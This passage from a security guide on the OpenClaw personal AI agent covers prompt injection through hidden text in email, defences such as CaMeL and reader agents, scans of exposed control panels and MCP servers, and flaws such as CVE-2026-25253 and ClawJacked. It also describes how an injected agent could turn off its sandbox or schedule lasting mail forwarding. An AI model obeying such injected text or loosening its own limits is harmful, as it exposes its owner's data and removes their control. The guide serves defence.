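Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make it more likely that somebody will notice. Both points are fair, but they apply less well to a personal agent. An attacker can install OpenClaw and practise unseen on their own copy, although they would have to guess the owner's settings. An attacker who doesn't care whose mail they steal can also send one email to each of a thousand people. At a 1%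 success rate, about ten would have their mail stolen, and none would have received a suspicious number of messages.

### Removing one part of the attack

An operator can avoid relying on these percentages by making sure that a manipulated model can't complete the theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is named for the three things that together make such a theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The assistant's email connection alone gives it all three.

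Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and also covers harms other than theft. It says that within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three for a task should not work on its own. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should provide another reliable check. Meta says the rule should apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

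Each way of applying the rule to the assistant has a drawback. If it reads mail only from trusted senders, it can keep its access to the mailbox and calendar and act without asking. But it will miss the first email from a new dentist, and even trusted senders can send unsafe mail. A friend can forward a hostile email without noticing the hidden text, or an attacker can take over the friend's account.

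If the assistant has no access to private data or sensitive systems, it can browse the web and fill in forms freely. Meta's example is a research agent whose browser isn't signed in to anything. Such an assistant could compare dentists but couldn't look up Thursday's appointment. Meta says a prompt injection would then have no meaningful impact. That seems too strong, because the agent could still send spam or submit false information.

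The third choice is to let the assistant read everything but require the owner's approval before it emails a new person or changes the calendar. This keeps the most useful features and is probably the best fit for a personal assistant. The drawback is that it interrupts the owner, and Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning without reading it. In Meta's example of a travel agent, the agent also can't open web addresses it has composed itself, because the address can contain private data and the request delivers it to whoever runs the site.

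Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web and then gain access to private systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate with the outside. The order matters because any hostile text from the web stays in the model's input after the switch. For the same reason, starting a new session doesn't help if the agent saved that text to a memory file and loads it again.

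The rule depends on sorting inputs and tools correctly, and it doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Giving the untrusted text to a separate reader

OpenClaw's developers suggest using two agents. A reader agent, which has no tools or only read-only ones, opens the untrusted email and summarizes it. The main agent, which has the tools, sees only the summary. If hidden text in the email tells a reader agent without tools to forward a month of mail, the agent can't do it.

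The arrangement loses detail. If the owner asks whether the clinic's cancellation terms have changed, a summary may omit the relevant sentence, and the main agent can't look at the original without giving up the protection. The arrangement also requires at least one extra model call per document.

The summary can still carry an instruction. An accurate summary of a request includes the request, so the reader might write, "The clinic asks the owner to send recent correspondence to this address." The main agent may then treat that as an instruction. An attacker can also try to make the reader repeat the hidden text word for word. The main agent can't reliably tell whether a sentence came from the reader's own judgement or from the email.

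Restricting what the reader can return makes this much safer. For an appointment, the reader might have to return only a date and a time, and ordinary code could reject any other answer, such as an order to forward mail. The stranger could still supply a false date, and the method doesn't work for requests such as "tell me what this letter says", where the answer has to be free text.

### Fixing the plan before reading

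CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, combines a restricted reader with a plan made in advance. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the owner asks the assistant to find the clinic's email, put the new time in the calendar and reply to confirm. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

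1. A planning model sees the owner's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, with a step for each action.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model still doesn't see the text.
3. To find the new time, the interpreter gives the email to a second model with no tools. This model has to answer in a set format, such as a date and time.
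4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may receive it. Anything derived from that data inherits the restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might allow the time to go into the calendar but stop an email to an address that came from the body of a stranger's message, unless the owner approves.

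The hidden request to forward the mail fails because the program has no step for forwarding mail, and the stranger's text can't add one. Trying 200 wordings wouldn't change that, because the planning model never reads them. Repeated attempts could still help the stranger get the second model to return a false time or address. The labels are meant to limit what the agent does with such values, but they don't show whether a value is correct.

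CaMeL's labels also address the problem that Hardy found in Tymshare's compiler, which couldn't keep two sources of authority apart. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares the design with a sandbox that permits outgoing email. The sandbox can't distinguish a harmless email from one that contains stolen data, but CaMeL can check where the contents came from. CaMeL also works without retraining the model, so a company can use it with a model it only rents.

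On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%. These results used 2025 models, and newer models may write better plans.

The main limitation is that some requests can't be fully planned before the agent reads anything, and a better planning model wouldn't change that. If the owner says "do whatever the clinic's email asks", the actions depend on the untrusted text. The owner has to either read the email and give a more specific request, or let the text influence the plan and lose some of the protection. Somebody also has to write the security policies. If these are too strict, the owner will get frequent approval requests and may stop reading them.

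*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of Python, because features such as flexible data types make it hard to prove in advance where a program's data can go. A stricter language would make such proofs easier, but developers might find it harder to use.

An operator can't get the same protection by changing a setting in OpenClaw. Its model reads the result of each tool call before choosing the next call, so an email it reads can influence everything the agent does next. Adopting CaMeL's design would mean replacing that cycle with a plan that the email can't change.

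## How many agent control panels can be reached from the internet, and why?

In the most recent count, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 54,000 OpenClaw control panels reachable from the internet. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reported the figure on 13 October. An attacker who gets into a panel can command the agent directly, without hiding instructions in an email. But the count doesn't show how many of those panels a stranger could get into.

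### How a scan recognises a panel

A machine accepts network connections on numbered ports, and OpenClaw's gateway uses port 18789 by default. A scanner tries to connect to public internet addresses. When a machine responds, the scanner requests its web page and compares it with pages from known OpenClaw installations.

The simplest way to identify a control panel is by its page title. In January, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after the project's earlier names. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) also used the page's HTTP headers, contents, security certificate and script file names, which change with each build and so can reveal which version a machine is running. The security company Modat found machines through the announcements that the software sends to help nearby devices find it, then checked port 18789 on each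 one.

Every method of counting panels misses some. Hunt.io found roughly 17,500 panels, but only 47% were on the default port, 18789. A scan of that port alone would have missed the rest, most of them on ports 80 and 443, which ordinary websites use. Censys's January search left out the title "OpenClaw Control", which had begun to appear the day before.

All these clues are visible before login, so a scan can show that a panel is reachable without testing whether it has a password.

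### What "exposed" can mean

Reports about exposed agents often merge four conditions:

- **Reachable:** a stranger's browser can load the panel, even if it shows only a login page.
- **Reachable without a login:** the stranger can also use the panel.
- **Running a vulnerable version:** the software has a known flaw that the operator hasn't patched.
- **Broken into:** somebody has actually used the panel or a flaw to take control.

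Censys found that most of the panels it counted in January required a token, so they were reachable but not open to everyone. An installation can also be vulnerable without being reachable from the internet. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that a flaw fixed in release 2026.1.29 affected even gateways that listened only on loopback, because the attack went through the owner's browser.

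Hunt.io called every panel it found vulnerable to that flaw, although a page title can't show whether the operator has installed the fix. It also described the flaw differently, as a page that gave out stored credentials without a login. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) reports confirmed exploitation and data breaches in several countries, but the explanation below it refers to researchers demonstrating an attack, which is weaker evidence.

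The most repeated statistic, that 63% of OpenClaw deployments had a problem, comes from SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* describes these deployments as vulnerable, while SiliconANGLE (2026) describes them as "classified as exploitable". Some papers have since repeated the figure as the share of deployments with no login, a claim that neither report makes.

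The 63% is hard to reproduce even as a measure of vulnerability. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of the 40,214 instances it had found, or 32%, as open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives the vulnerable share as 35.4%. Dividing 15,200 vulnerable instances by 42,900 addresses, both from slightly later HEAL Security figures, gives the same percentage, but it isn't a true share of either instances or addresses. The 63% may include less serious flaws, but it shouldn't be used as a measure of missing logins.

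SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to "prior breach activity". SiliconANGLE took this to mean some of the machines had already been compromised. That is possible, but cloud companies reassign addresses between customers, and an earlier breach may have had nothing to do with OpenClaw.

There is better evidence that attackers are looking for exposed panels. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on port 18789 and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more sophisticated ones ignored the model and tried to get past the gateway's login. These attempts on a decoy don't show how many real panels attackers have entered.

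According to Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, Censys could read the version on 89% of 113,926 exposed servers running n8n, a program for linking apps and AI models into automated workflows. Of the servers with a readable version, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Censys noted that exposure alone doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised. According to the same report, the number of exposed AI servers of all kinds grew 63% between October 2025 and July 2026.

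### Comparing the counts

Cruz works for Bitsight, another security ratings company, which scanned the whole internet for OpenClaw once a day from 27 January to 8 February. The March figure below comes from a Censys search reported in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys: panels with either of the two older page titles |
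| 3 February | About 17,500 | Hunt.io: panels with any of the three page titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Cruz: different instances seen on port 18789 over the whole period |
| 9 February | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine, from SecurityScorecard: instances on 28,663 addresses |
| Later in February | About 135,000 | CyberDesserts, from SecurityScorecard: instances |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, from Censys: live instances on four ports |
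| 13 October | More than 54,000 | Sabin, from Censys: control panels |

Bitsight's figure is a running total, so it includes panels that had disappeared by the end of the period. SecurityScorecard's search used the panel's browser icon, certificates and domain names as well as its title. According to Techzine, an initial search by title alone found 24,034 instances.

SecurityScorecard attributes the growth in its count to people adopting OpenClaw. Adoption was certainly growing, but part of the jump to 135,000 may come from how it counted. HEAL Security's 42,900 addresses were in 82 countries, and Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenClaw Security* also gives 82 countries for the 135,000 instances. If both figures describe roughly the same moment, addresses had grown by half since the first report while instances had more than tripled. One machine can probably count as several instances if its panel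 answers on several ports or under several domain names.

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, and credits the security warnings, but the two counts it compares are too different to show this. One is from SecurityScorecard, and the other is from Censys and covered only port 18789 and three nearby ports. Hunt.io had found in February that the default port accounted for only 47% of panels. If that share was the same in March, though it may have changed, the full number would have been about 133,000, and exposure would hardly have fallen.

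Some reported counts are much higher. Claw Times reports that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live Censys search in spring 2026 and got almost half a million results, up from 230,000 a week earlier. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, by fanweixiao, describes a public list with 605,904 entries. Censys's own figures, published later in the year, were much lower, with OpenClaw at less than half of n8n's 113,926. A broad search may also pick up pages that only mention OpenClaw.

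The evidence suggests that tens of thousands of agent control panels can be reached from the internet, possibly more than 100,000 at times. It doesn't establish how many of them don't require a login.

### Where OpenClaw listens by default

SecurityScorecard blamed much of the exposure on OpenClaw's default setting. Techzine reports the company's claim that the software automatically listened on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network connection the machine has, including any public one. But Censys had written on 31 January that OpenClaw listened only locally by default, and the project's documentation describes the same default.

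Whether OpenClaw's gateway listens on all network interfaces by default depends on how the operator installed it. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026) compares SecurityScorecard's claim with the code of release 2026.2.6-3. In an ordinary command-line installation, the gateway used an address given at start-up or in the saved settings, and loopback if there was neither. The project's file for Docker Compose, a tool that sets up containers from a written configuration, made the gateway listen on all interfaces. SecurityScorecard described the Docker Compose setting correctly but was wrong to call it the default for everyone. The analysis takes OpenClaw's side on most points, but it cites the relevant line of code here, so others can check this finding.

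Another explanation, from Tech Jack Solutions, is that earlier versions listened on all interfaces until the 2026.4 releases changed this. The February code contradicts that, at least for that release. The default in older releases is less certain. About 78% of the panels in SecurityScorecard's first count still carried the names Clawdbot or Moltbot, and according to the analysis, those versions may have been more permissive. However, Censys described the default as local while it was counting panels under those same names.

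According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, containers are still the exception. The gateway listens on 0.0.0.0 if it detects that it is running in one and the operator hasn't chosen a setting. It does this because a container has its own loopback address, separate from the host machine's, and Docker's usual way of passing connections into a container wouldn't reach a gateway that listened only on that address.

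The container default doesn't put an open panel on the internet by itself. The standalone image doesn't publish a port on the host machine, so the operator or a configuration file has to publish one. The gateway also won't start if it is set to listen beyond loopback, unless the operator has set up a login. Release 2026.2.6-3 already had this requirement, but Cruz notes that operators could run versions from before the project was named OpenClaw without a login.

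### How a private panel becomes public

Suppose the owner of the assistant on the rented server wants to open its control panel from a phone. With the gateway on loopback, the phone can't connect. Cruz describes the easiest way around this, choosing the setup option "LAN" (local area network). The gateway then listens on every interface. On a home computer, this usually opens the panel only to other devices in the house, because the router blocks connections from outside. A rented server usually has its own public address, so the same option can open the panel to the whole internet.

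In a sample of 2,500 addresses with exposed panels, Hunt.io found that 98.6% belonged to cloud or hosting companies. It concluded that most were deliberate server installations. That is probably right, but an owner who deliberately installs an agent on a server can still expose its panel by accident.

The owner who chooses "LAN" may then see an error, because the panel required either a secure connection or a browser on the same machine. Cruz found two common workarounds. Some people turned on a setting that relaxed the check, leaving only a password or token, and the software accepted even "a" as a token. Others put a reverse proxy on the server, so the gateway treated outside connections as local, as the BlueBubbles adapter had. Cruz warns that this could leave the panel with no login. Later releases changed how the gateway handles proxies and weak tokens.

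Docker can expose a panel even when the owner has tried to block it. Suppose the owner runs OpenClaw in a container and uses UFW, a common firewall tool for Linux, to close port 18789:

1. The gateway listens on all interfaces inside its container.
2. The owner publishes port 18789, which tells Docker to pass connections on that port of the server to the container.
3. Docker adds its own firewall rules to make this work, as Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains.
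4. A connection arrives from the internet. The owner's UFW rule covers traffic meant for programs running directly on the server, but Docker forwards this traffic to a container, so it follows a different set of rules. The panel answers.

The owner's firewall settings still list the port as closed, so only a test from another machine would show that it is open. OpenClaw's documentation gives firewall rules that do apply to Docker's traffic, but warns that IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, needs a separate set. An owner who fixes only the IPv4 rules may leave the panel reachable over IPv6.

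Operators who receive chat messages by webhook have a reason to accept outside connections. According to the guide from Kunpeng, Huawei's server chip brand, closing public access stops channels such as Feishu and WeChat from working. The gateway serves its control panel and handles other web requests on the same port, so opening that port for chat messages also makes the panel reachable unless something in front of the gateway separates the two.

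CyberDesserts notes that a scan of a company's registered IP addresses won't find an agent that an employee runs on a personal cloud account, even if the agent holds work credentials.

### Tool servers

Agents also depend on tools that run on other machines. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An agent connects to an MCP server to use the tools it offers, such as one that searches a customer database. If the server has no login, a stranger can connect and call the tools directly.

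MCP servers can become exposed for much the same reason as OpenClaw's panel. Many run on the user's own computer, where the agent starts them as local programs and outsiders can't connect. The first version of the MCP standard didn't require a login for remote servers. Developers can now put a server on a hosting platform that automatically gives it a public address and doesn't require a login either.

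*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) is the larger of two studies of the problem. The team took 28,715 candidate addresses from two internet search services and sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection. 7,973 replied as working MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of those 7,973 by hand and found one false match.

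About 41% of the servers offered their tools with no login. Another 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on their account at another service without sharing the password. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 41% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers would leak valuable data.

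Requiring a login didn't make a server secure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Many of the flaws could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. The 119 were not a random sample, because the researchers chose only servers that let new client programs register automatically, and 96.6% of them had flaws in that feature. The researchers also had to leave out 316 servers that were behind strict company access controls and may have been better protected.

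*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), published in August, describes a smaller but more intrusive scan. The scan drew on eleven sources, including software registries, and ran four times between 15 and 24 July. Padilla confirmed 640 different servers and tested 414 of them by sending requests to their tools, which led to 68 vulnerability reports.

Padilla's main result is that 91.8% of the tested servers had no OAuth layer. Padilla later calls this a "rate of unauthenticated servers", which is wrong, because a server without OAuth can still require a fixed token or key. In the third run, which did record missing logins, 106 of 464 servers (about 23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Padilla also excluded from testing the servers that demanded a login at the first connection, which probably raised the 91.8% figure.

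Zhou and colleagues found that about 70% of servers lacked OAuth and 41% lacked any login. The servers in Padilla's study were less likely to have OAuth but more likely to require some credential. The difference may reflect how each study found its servers, and neither used a random sample of the internet.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run shell commands without a login. The count relies on the tools' names and descriptions, so some may have been less powerful than they appeared. If even a small share worked as described, a stranger could run commands on those machines without having to trick a model.

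Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were offline by 24 July. Padilla suggests that many were temporary previews, automated test runs or programs on developers' laptops. Attackers have less time to find a short-lived server, but its owner is also harder to warn, and the same faulty code may reappear at another address. The servers that Padilla rated most dangerous were more likely to stay online, with only nine of 41 going offline over the same three days.

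## How is a control panel kept private?

Operators usually leave the gateway on loopback and reach the panel through something that checks who is connecting, such as a private network. The panel's own login is a second barrier. An operator needs both, because in early 2026 a web page in the owner's browser could attack a panel that listened only on loopback.

### What a panel gives its user

Anyone who logs in to OpenClaw's panel with full rights can do nearly everything its owner can. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, lists the commands that were available to such a user in February. Luz is research lead at Oasis Security, a company that sells access controls for software accounts. The user could:

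- read every past conversation and the recent logs
- give the agent orders, and send messages through its chat accounts
- change the gateway's settings and install skills
- rewrite the files that hold the agent's memory and instructions
- create scheduled jobs
- approve new devices, and run commands on paired ones if their own rules allowed it

The gateway hides passwords and keys when it displays its settings, so an intruder can't copy them from the page. But the intruder can order the agent to read the files that contain them. OpenClaw's security guide lists where each file is, including those that hold the WhatsApp login and the keys for the model. The agent on the rented server can run any command its user account allows, so a panel login gives an intruder about as much access as a login to the server, plus access to the mailbox and the calendar.

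A program that connects to an OpenClaw gateway's web interface with the gateway's token or password gets full operator rights, even if it requests fewer. The owner therefore can't use these credentials to grant limited access. OpenClaw's developers recommend a separate gateway for anyone who shouldn't have full rights.

### Ways to reach the panel from elsewhere

OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* ranks the ways to open a gateway to other machines and tells operators to choose the narrowest one that meets their needs. The table follows that order and adds Tailscale's public option.

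| Way in | What checks the visitor | What a stranger on the internet sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSH tunnel | The server's SSH login, then the gateway's token or password | An SSH port, but no panel |
| Tailscale Serve | Tailscale, then the gateway | No panel |
| Listening on a private network | The gateway's token or password | No panel, if the firewall works |
| Identity-checking proxy | The proxy | The proxy's login page |
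| Tailscale Funnel | The gateway's password | The panel's login page |

SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote server. In an SSH tunnel, a program on the owner's laptop accepts connections from the laptop's browser and passes them, encrypted, to the server. The SSH software there connects to the gateway on loopback. Because this connection comes from the gateway's own machine, the gateway needs no new network setting. A tunnel works well on a laptop but is awkward on a phone, which needs a separate SSH app.

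Tailscale joins a person's devices into a private encrypted network called a tailnet. With its Serve feature, the gateway again stays on loopback. When the owner opens the panel on a phone, Tailscale passes the connection to a port that OpenClaw reserves for these connections and attaches the name of the phone's Tailscale account. Any program can attach a name to a request, so OpenClaw uses the Tailscale software on the server to look up which account the phone's address belongs to. If that account matches the attached name, the panel can open without a token.

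The check shows that the account name is genuine, but on a tailnet shared with family or colleagues, the owner still has to use Tailscale's access rules to decide who can reach the server. OpenClaw's *Tailscale* also advises operators to turn off tokenless login if untrusted code might run on the server. An agent that strangers can manipulate into running commands comes close to meeting that condition, so there is good reason to keep requiring a token.

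Funnel, another Tailscale feature, gives the panel a public web address. OpenClaw won't start in this mode unless the operator has set a password, but anyone who finds the address can load the login page and try to guess it. The names Serve and Funnel don't make the difference obvious. An owner who wants only their own devices to connect should use Serve.

An operator can instead make the gateway listen directly on a home, office or Tailscale network. This setup relies on the firewall to admit only known devices. On an ordinary local network, the connection may also be unencrypted, so anyone who intercepts the traffic could read the token.

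Companies often use an identity-checking proxy, a program that requires visitors to sign in with their work account before it forwards anything. The proxy adds the person's name to each request, and the gateway accepts that name without asking for a token. If the proxy is wrong about who someone is, the gateway will be too. The operator has to do four things to make this safe:

- block every route to the gateway that doesn't pass through the proxy
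- tell the gateway the proxy's exact address, so that it accepts names from nowhere else
- make the proxy delete any name that a visitor has added to the request
- list who may use this gateway, if the proxy also serves other people

The runbook advises against forwarding a public port straight to the gateway. An operator who needs public access should put an identity-checking proxy in front of the gateway and add encryption, limits on repeated attempts and strict allowlists.

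### Tokens, devices and guessing

OpenClaw's setup program creates a token even if the gateway listens only on loopback, so other programs on the machine have to log in too. If the operator hasn't configured a valid login method, the gateway refuses connections to the panel. It won't start if the token is blank, an example copied from the documentation, or the word "undefined" or "null", which faulty scripts can insert where a value is missing.

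OpenClaw's audit command flags any token under 24 characters, but only with a warning. The developers suggest generating a token of 64 random characters, which is too long to guess at any speed, while a password that a person made up may be on a list of common passwords.

The panel also requires device pairing. Each browser creates and stores a secret key, which it uses to sign its connections. When a new browser connects from another machine, the owner normally has to approve it once, so someone who steals the token can't immediately open the panel from their own laptop. Pairing a chat account is different because it lets a person message the agent but not administer it. The token still needs protection, because other parts of the gateway's web interface accept it as proof of full rights.

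OpenClaw approves a new browser automatically if it connects directly over loopback. The reasoning is that someone already using the machine could approve it anyway.

To slow password guessing, the gateway locks out an address for five minutes after ten wrong attempts within a minute, according to OpenClaw's *Rate limiting*. Staying under that limit allows nine guesses a minute from one address, so trying 10,000 common passwords would take about 18.5 hours. An attacker with many addresses could go faster.

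A limit on login attempts works only if the code counts them correctly. The GitHub Advisory Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, describes a mistake in how OpenClaw limited webhook logins. The code treated the older and newer ways of writing the same internet address as two clients, so an attacker got 40 guesses a minute instead of 20. The fix was to convert every address to one form before counting.

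### When strangers look local

Listening on loopback ensures only that a connection to the gateway comes from a program on the same machine. That program may be passing on a stranger's request.

A reverse proxy on the same server can make outside requests appear to come from the server itself, which led the BlueBubbles adapter and some early OpenClaw panels to treat strangers as local users. A properly configured proxy adds a header, a line of information about the request, that gives the visitor's real address. OpenClaw now checks for such headers. If they come from a proxy that the operator hasn't listed, the gateway refuses the request before checking any password.

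If visitors can write the header themselves, the proxy has to be listed and also has to replace any address they supply. If it only adds the real address, the gateway may receive a false one too.

Some simpler forwarding programs pass on the raw connection without adding headers. OpenClaw can't distinguish these connections from local ones, and its developers warn operators not to rely on such a program to protect remote access. The gateway can't distinguish connections through an SSH tunnel from local ones either, but SSH has already checked who is connecting.

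The owner's browser is another local program that handles strangers' content. If OpenClaw runs on the owner's laptop and the owner opens a recipe site, the site's code runs in the browser, on the same machine as the gateway. Browsers normally stop a page from reading responses from another site unless that site allows it, but Luz explains that they don't apply this rule to WebSockets, the long-lived connections that OpenClaw's panel uses. The browser only sends the page's origin (the site it came from), and the server must accept or reject the connection.

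Browsers had begun to close this gap, but too unevenly for an operator to count on them to stop a web page from reaching the gateway. When Luz wrote in February 2026, Chrome and Edge asked for permission before a public page made ordinary requests to the local machine, but not before it opened a WebSocket. Firefox's protection covered WebSockets but was on by default only for people using its strict privacy setting. Safari blocked unencrypted local connections from secure pages.

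### CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked

Two flaws disclosed in February 2026 let a hostile web page take over a gateway on loopback. They had different causes, and operators had to install a different release to fix each one, but some write-ups treat them as a single flaw. Rootshell (2026), for example, describes ClawJacked but gives it the other flaw's number, CVE-2026-25253.

CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in the control panel's page. The page could take the gateway's address from the link that opened it. As soon as it loaded, it connected to that address without checking it and sent the owner's saved token. If the link contained an attacker's address, the page would send the token to the attacker, who could use it to change the sandbox and tool settings and then run commands on the owner's machine. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration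 From gatewayUrl* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

The flaw affected anyone who had logged in to the panel. Loopback didn't help, and a longer token wouldn't have either, because the owner's own browser sent the token out. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports that release 2026.1.29 came out on 30 January. That release made the page ask the owner to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. The confirmation stops the token from being stolen silently, but an owner who confirms without reading the address could still send it to the wrong place.

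ClawJacked, which Oasis Security published on 26 February, was in the gateway. It needed three weaknesses together:

- **Origin checks:** The gateway checked a connection's origin only if the connecting program identified itself as the panel or the web chat. It assumed that other programs weren't running in a browser and didn't check them, but a web page could claim to be one of those programs.
- **Device pairing:** The gateway treated the browser's connection as local and approved the page as a new device without telling the owner.
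- **Guessing:** The limit on wrong passwords didn't apply to loopback, so that owners couldn't lock themselves out.

Luz's team made more than 300 guesses a second from a web page. At that rate, trying a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about half a minute, instead of about 18.5 hours under the normal limit. Luz concludes that a password chosen by a person would be guessed. A long random token would not have been, so ClawJacked is less dangerous than CVE-2026-25253 for owners who had kept the token OpenClaw generated.

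OpenClaw's developers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report. In the current version, the limit on wrong guesses always applies to connections from web pages, including those over loopback. The gateway counts failures for each website separately, so a hostile page can't use up the owner's attempts. The gateway still doesn't lock out other local programs, but it makes them wait after each failure.

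The January release left ClawJacked open, but an operator who installed it and later read an account that merged the two flaws could easily have thought it fixed both. The defences also can't replace each other, because a random token protects against guessing but not against a panel that leaks the token.

Other parts of OpenClaw's code have also connected to unsuitable addresses or sent credentials to them. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026) describes a tool that put too few restrictions on the gateway address it accepted, so the server could try to connect to an address that someone else had picked. In July, GitLab Advisory Database's *message.action forwarding could send Gateway credentials to model-supplied loopback URLs* (2026) reported that the model could supply a local address to which OpenClaw would send the gateway's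 credentials. That flaw was narrower, since the receiving program had to be on the same machine. A more general remedy would be to send each credential only to the address it was issued for.

### Keeping the agent out of its own settings

An agent that can change its settings can remove its own limits. If instructions in a hostile email cause the model to turn off the sandbox, the sandbox stays off after the conversation ends. One successful injection could also create a lasting scheduled job, such as one that forwards the owner's new mail every morning.

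OpenClaw's agents have a tool called "gateway", which used to let the model change many settings. A list of forbidden settings was supposed to block any change that affected security. GitHub Advisory Database's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026) shows that the list left out many such settings, including the sandbox rules, the gateway's login and the choice of plugins. Release 2026.4.20 added them to the list.

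The list of forbidden settings still wasn't enough, because as the developers added features, they created settings that nobody put on it, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026). Some of these controlled how the agent ran commands or where it sent credentials. Release 2026.4.23 replaced the list with an allowlist, so the model could change only a few settings, such as its prompts and when it needed a mention to respond. If a developer forgets to add a new setting to an allowlist, the setting stays protected and the agent loses only the convenience of changing it.

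The developers have since removed the tool's ability to change settings, but it can still read them, restart the gateway and install updates. Only the owner can use it or "cron", the tool for scheduled jobs, and operators can't relax this restriction for other people who chat with the agent. But the restriction doesn't stop an instruction hidden in an email, because the agent may read the email in a conversation the owner started. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* therefore recommends blocking both tools for any agent that handles untrusted content.

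The agent can also change settings indirectly, by asking OpenClaw's built-in setup agent to do it. According to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, permitted changes take effect automatically in a conversation with Full Access, where the agent can run any command on the server without approval. In a more restricted conversation, a person has to approve them unless the operator has already given standing permission.

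When OpenClaw asks for approval to make a change, the owner has to press a button or enter a command with the request's ID, according to OpenClaw's setup documentation. Typing "yes" in the chat isn't enough. The approval covers only that exact change, and the request expires after ten minutes.

OpenClaw's previous documentation required approval in the operator's own interface for every change that an ordinary agent requested. The current default is more convenient, but it removes the approval step on the installations with the fewest other limits. Operators can restore this step by setting "autoApproveChanges" to false. Even under the default, the model can't automatically approve an increase in its own approval rights.

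The developers' choice has some justification, because an agent with unrestricted shell access can probably edit the settings file itself, whatever the setup agent allows. For the same reason, restoring the approval step achieves little unless the operator also restricts the agent's commands and file access.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a stronger separation in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). It advises operators to put the off switch, network limits and logging in a separate system that the agent can't reach. On the rented server, this could mean using the hosting company's firewall as well as the server's own. The agent couldn't change the company's firewall by running a command on the server unless it also had access to the hosting account.

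### Closing the assistant's panel

Suppose the owner chose the "LAN" option and made up a password to use the panel from a phone. Before changing anything, the owner should write down the current settings, who can message the agent and which accounts it can use, then make a backup and run OpenClaw's security audit. The settings below combine the runbook's starting point with the measures described above.

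| Setting | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the gateway listens | Every network interface | Loopback only |
| How the phone connects | The server's public address | Tailscale Serve |
| Login | A password the owner made up | A long random token, required over Tailscale too |
| Direct messages | One shared session | A separate session for each sender |
| Shell commands | Run without approval | Blocked |
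| Sandbox | Off | On for every session except the main one |
| "gateway" and "cron" tools | Available | Blocked |
| Settings changes the agent requests | Automatic | The owner approves each one |

These settings make the assistant less useful. It can't run even harmless commands to diagnose a fault, and it can't set its own reminders, though the owner can still create scheduled jobs in the panel. The runbook recommends loosening one setting and checking the result before loosening another.

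The owner then needs to test the panel from outside. OpenClaw's audit runs on the server and may miss a problem elsewhere in the network, such as Docker's way around the firewall. IMDA gives the same advice about limits in general, because a rule can be correctly written and still have no effect. It recommends deliberately trying things that should fail. For the assistant, the tests could be:

1. Turn off Tailscale and Wi-Fi on the phone, so that it uses the mobile network. Open the server's public address on port 18789. The connection should fail. A login page means that strangers can still reach the panel.
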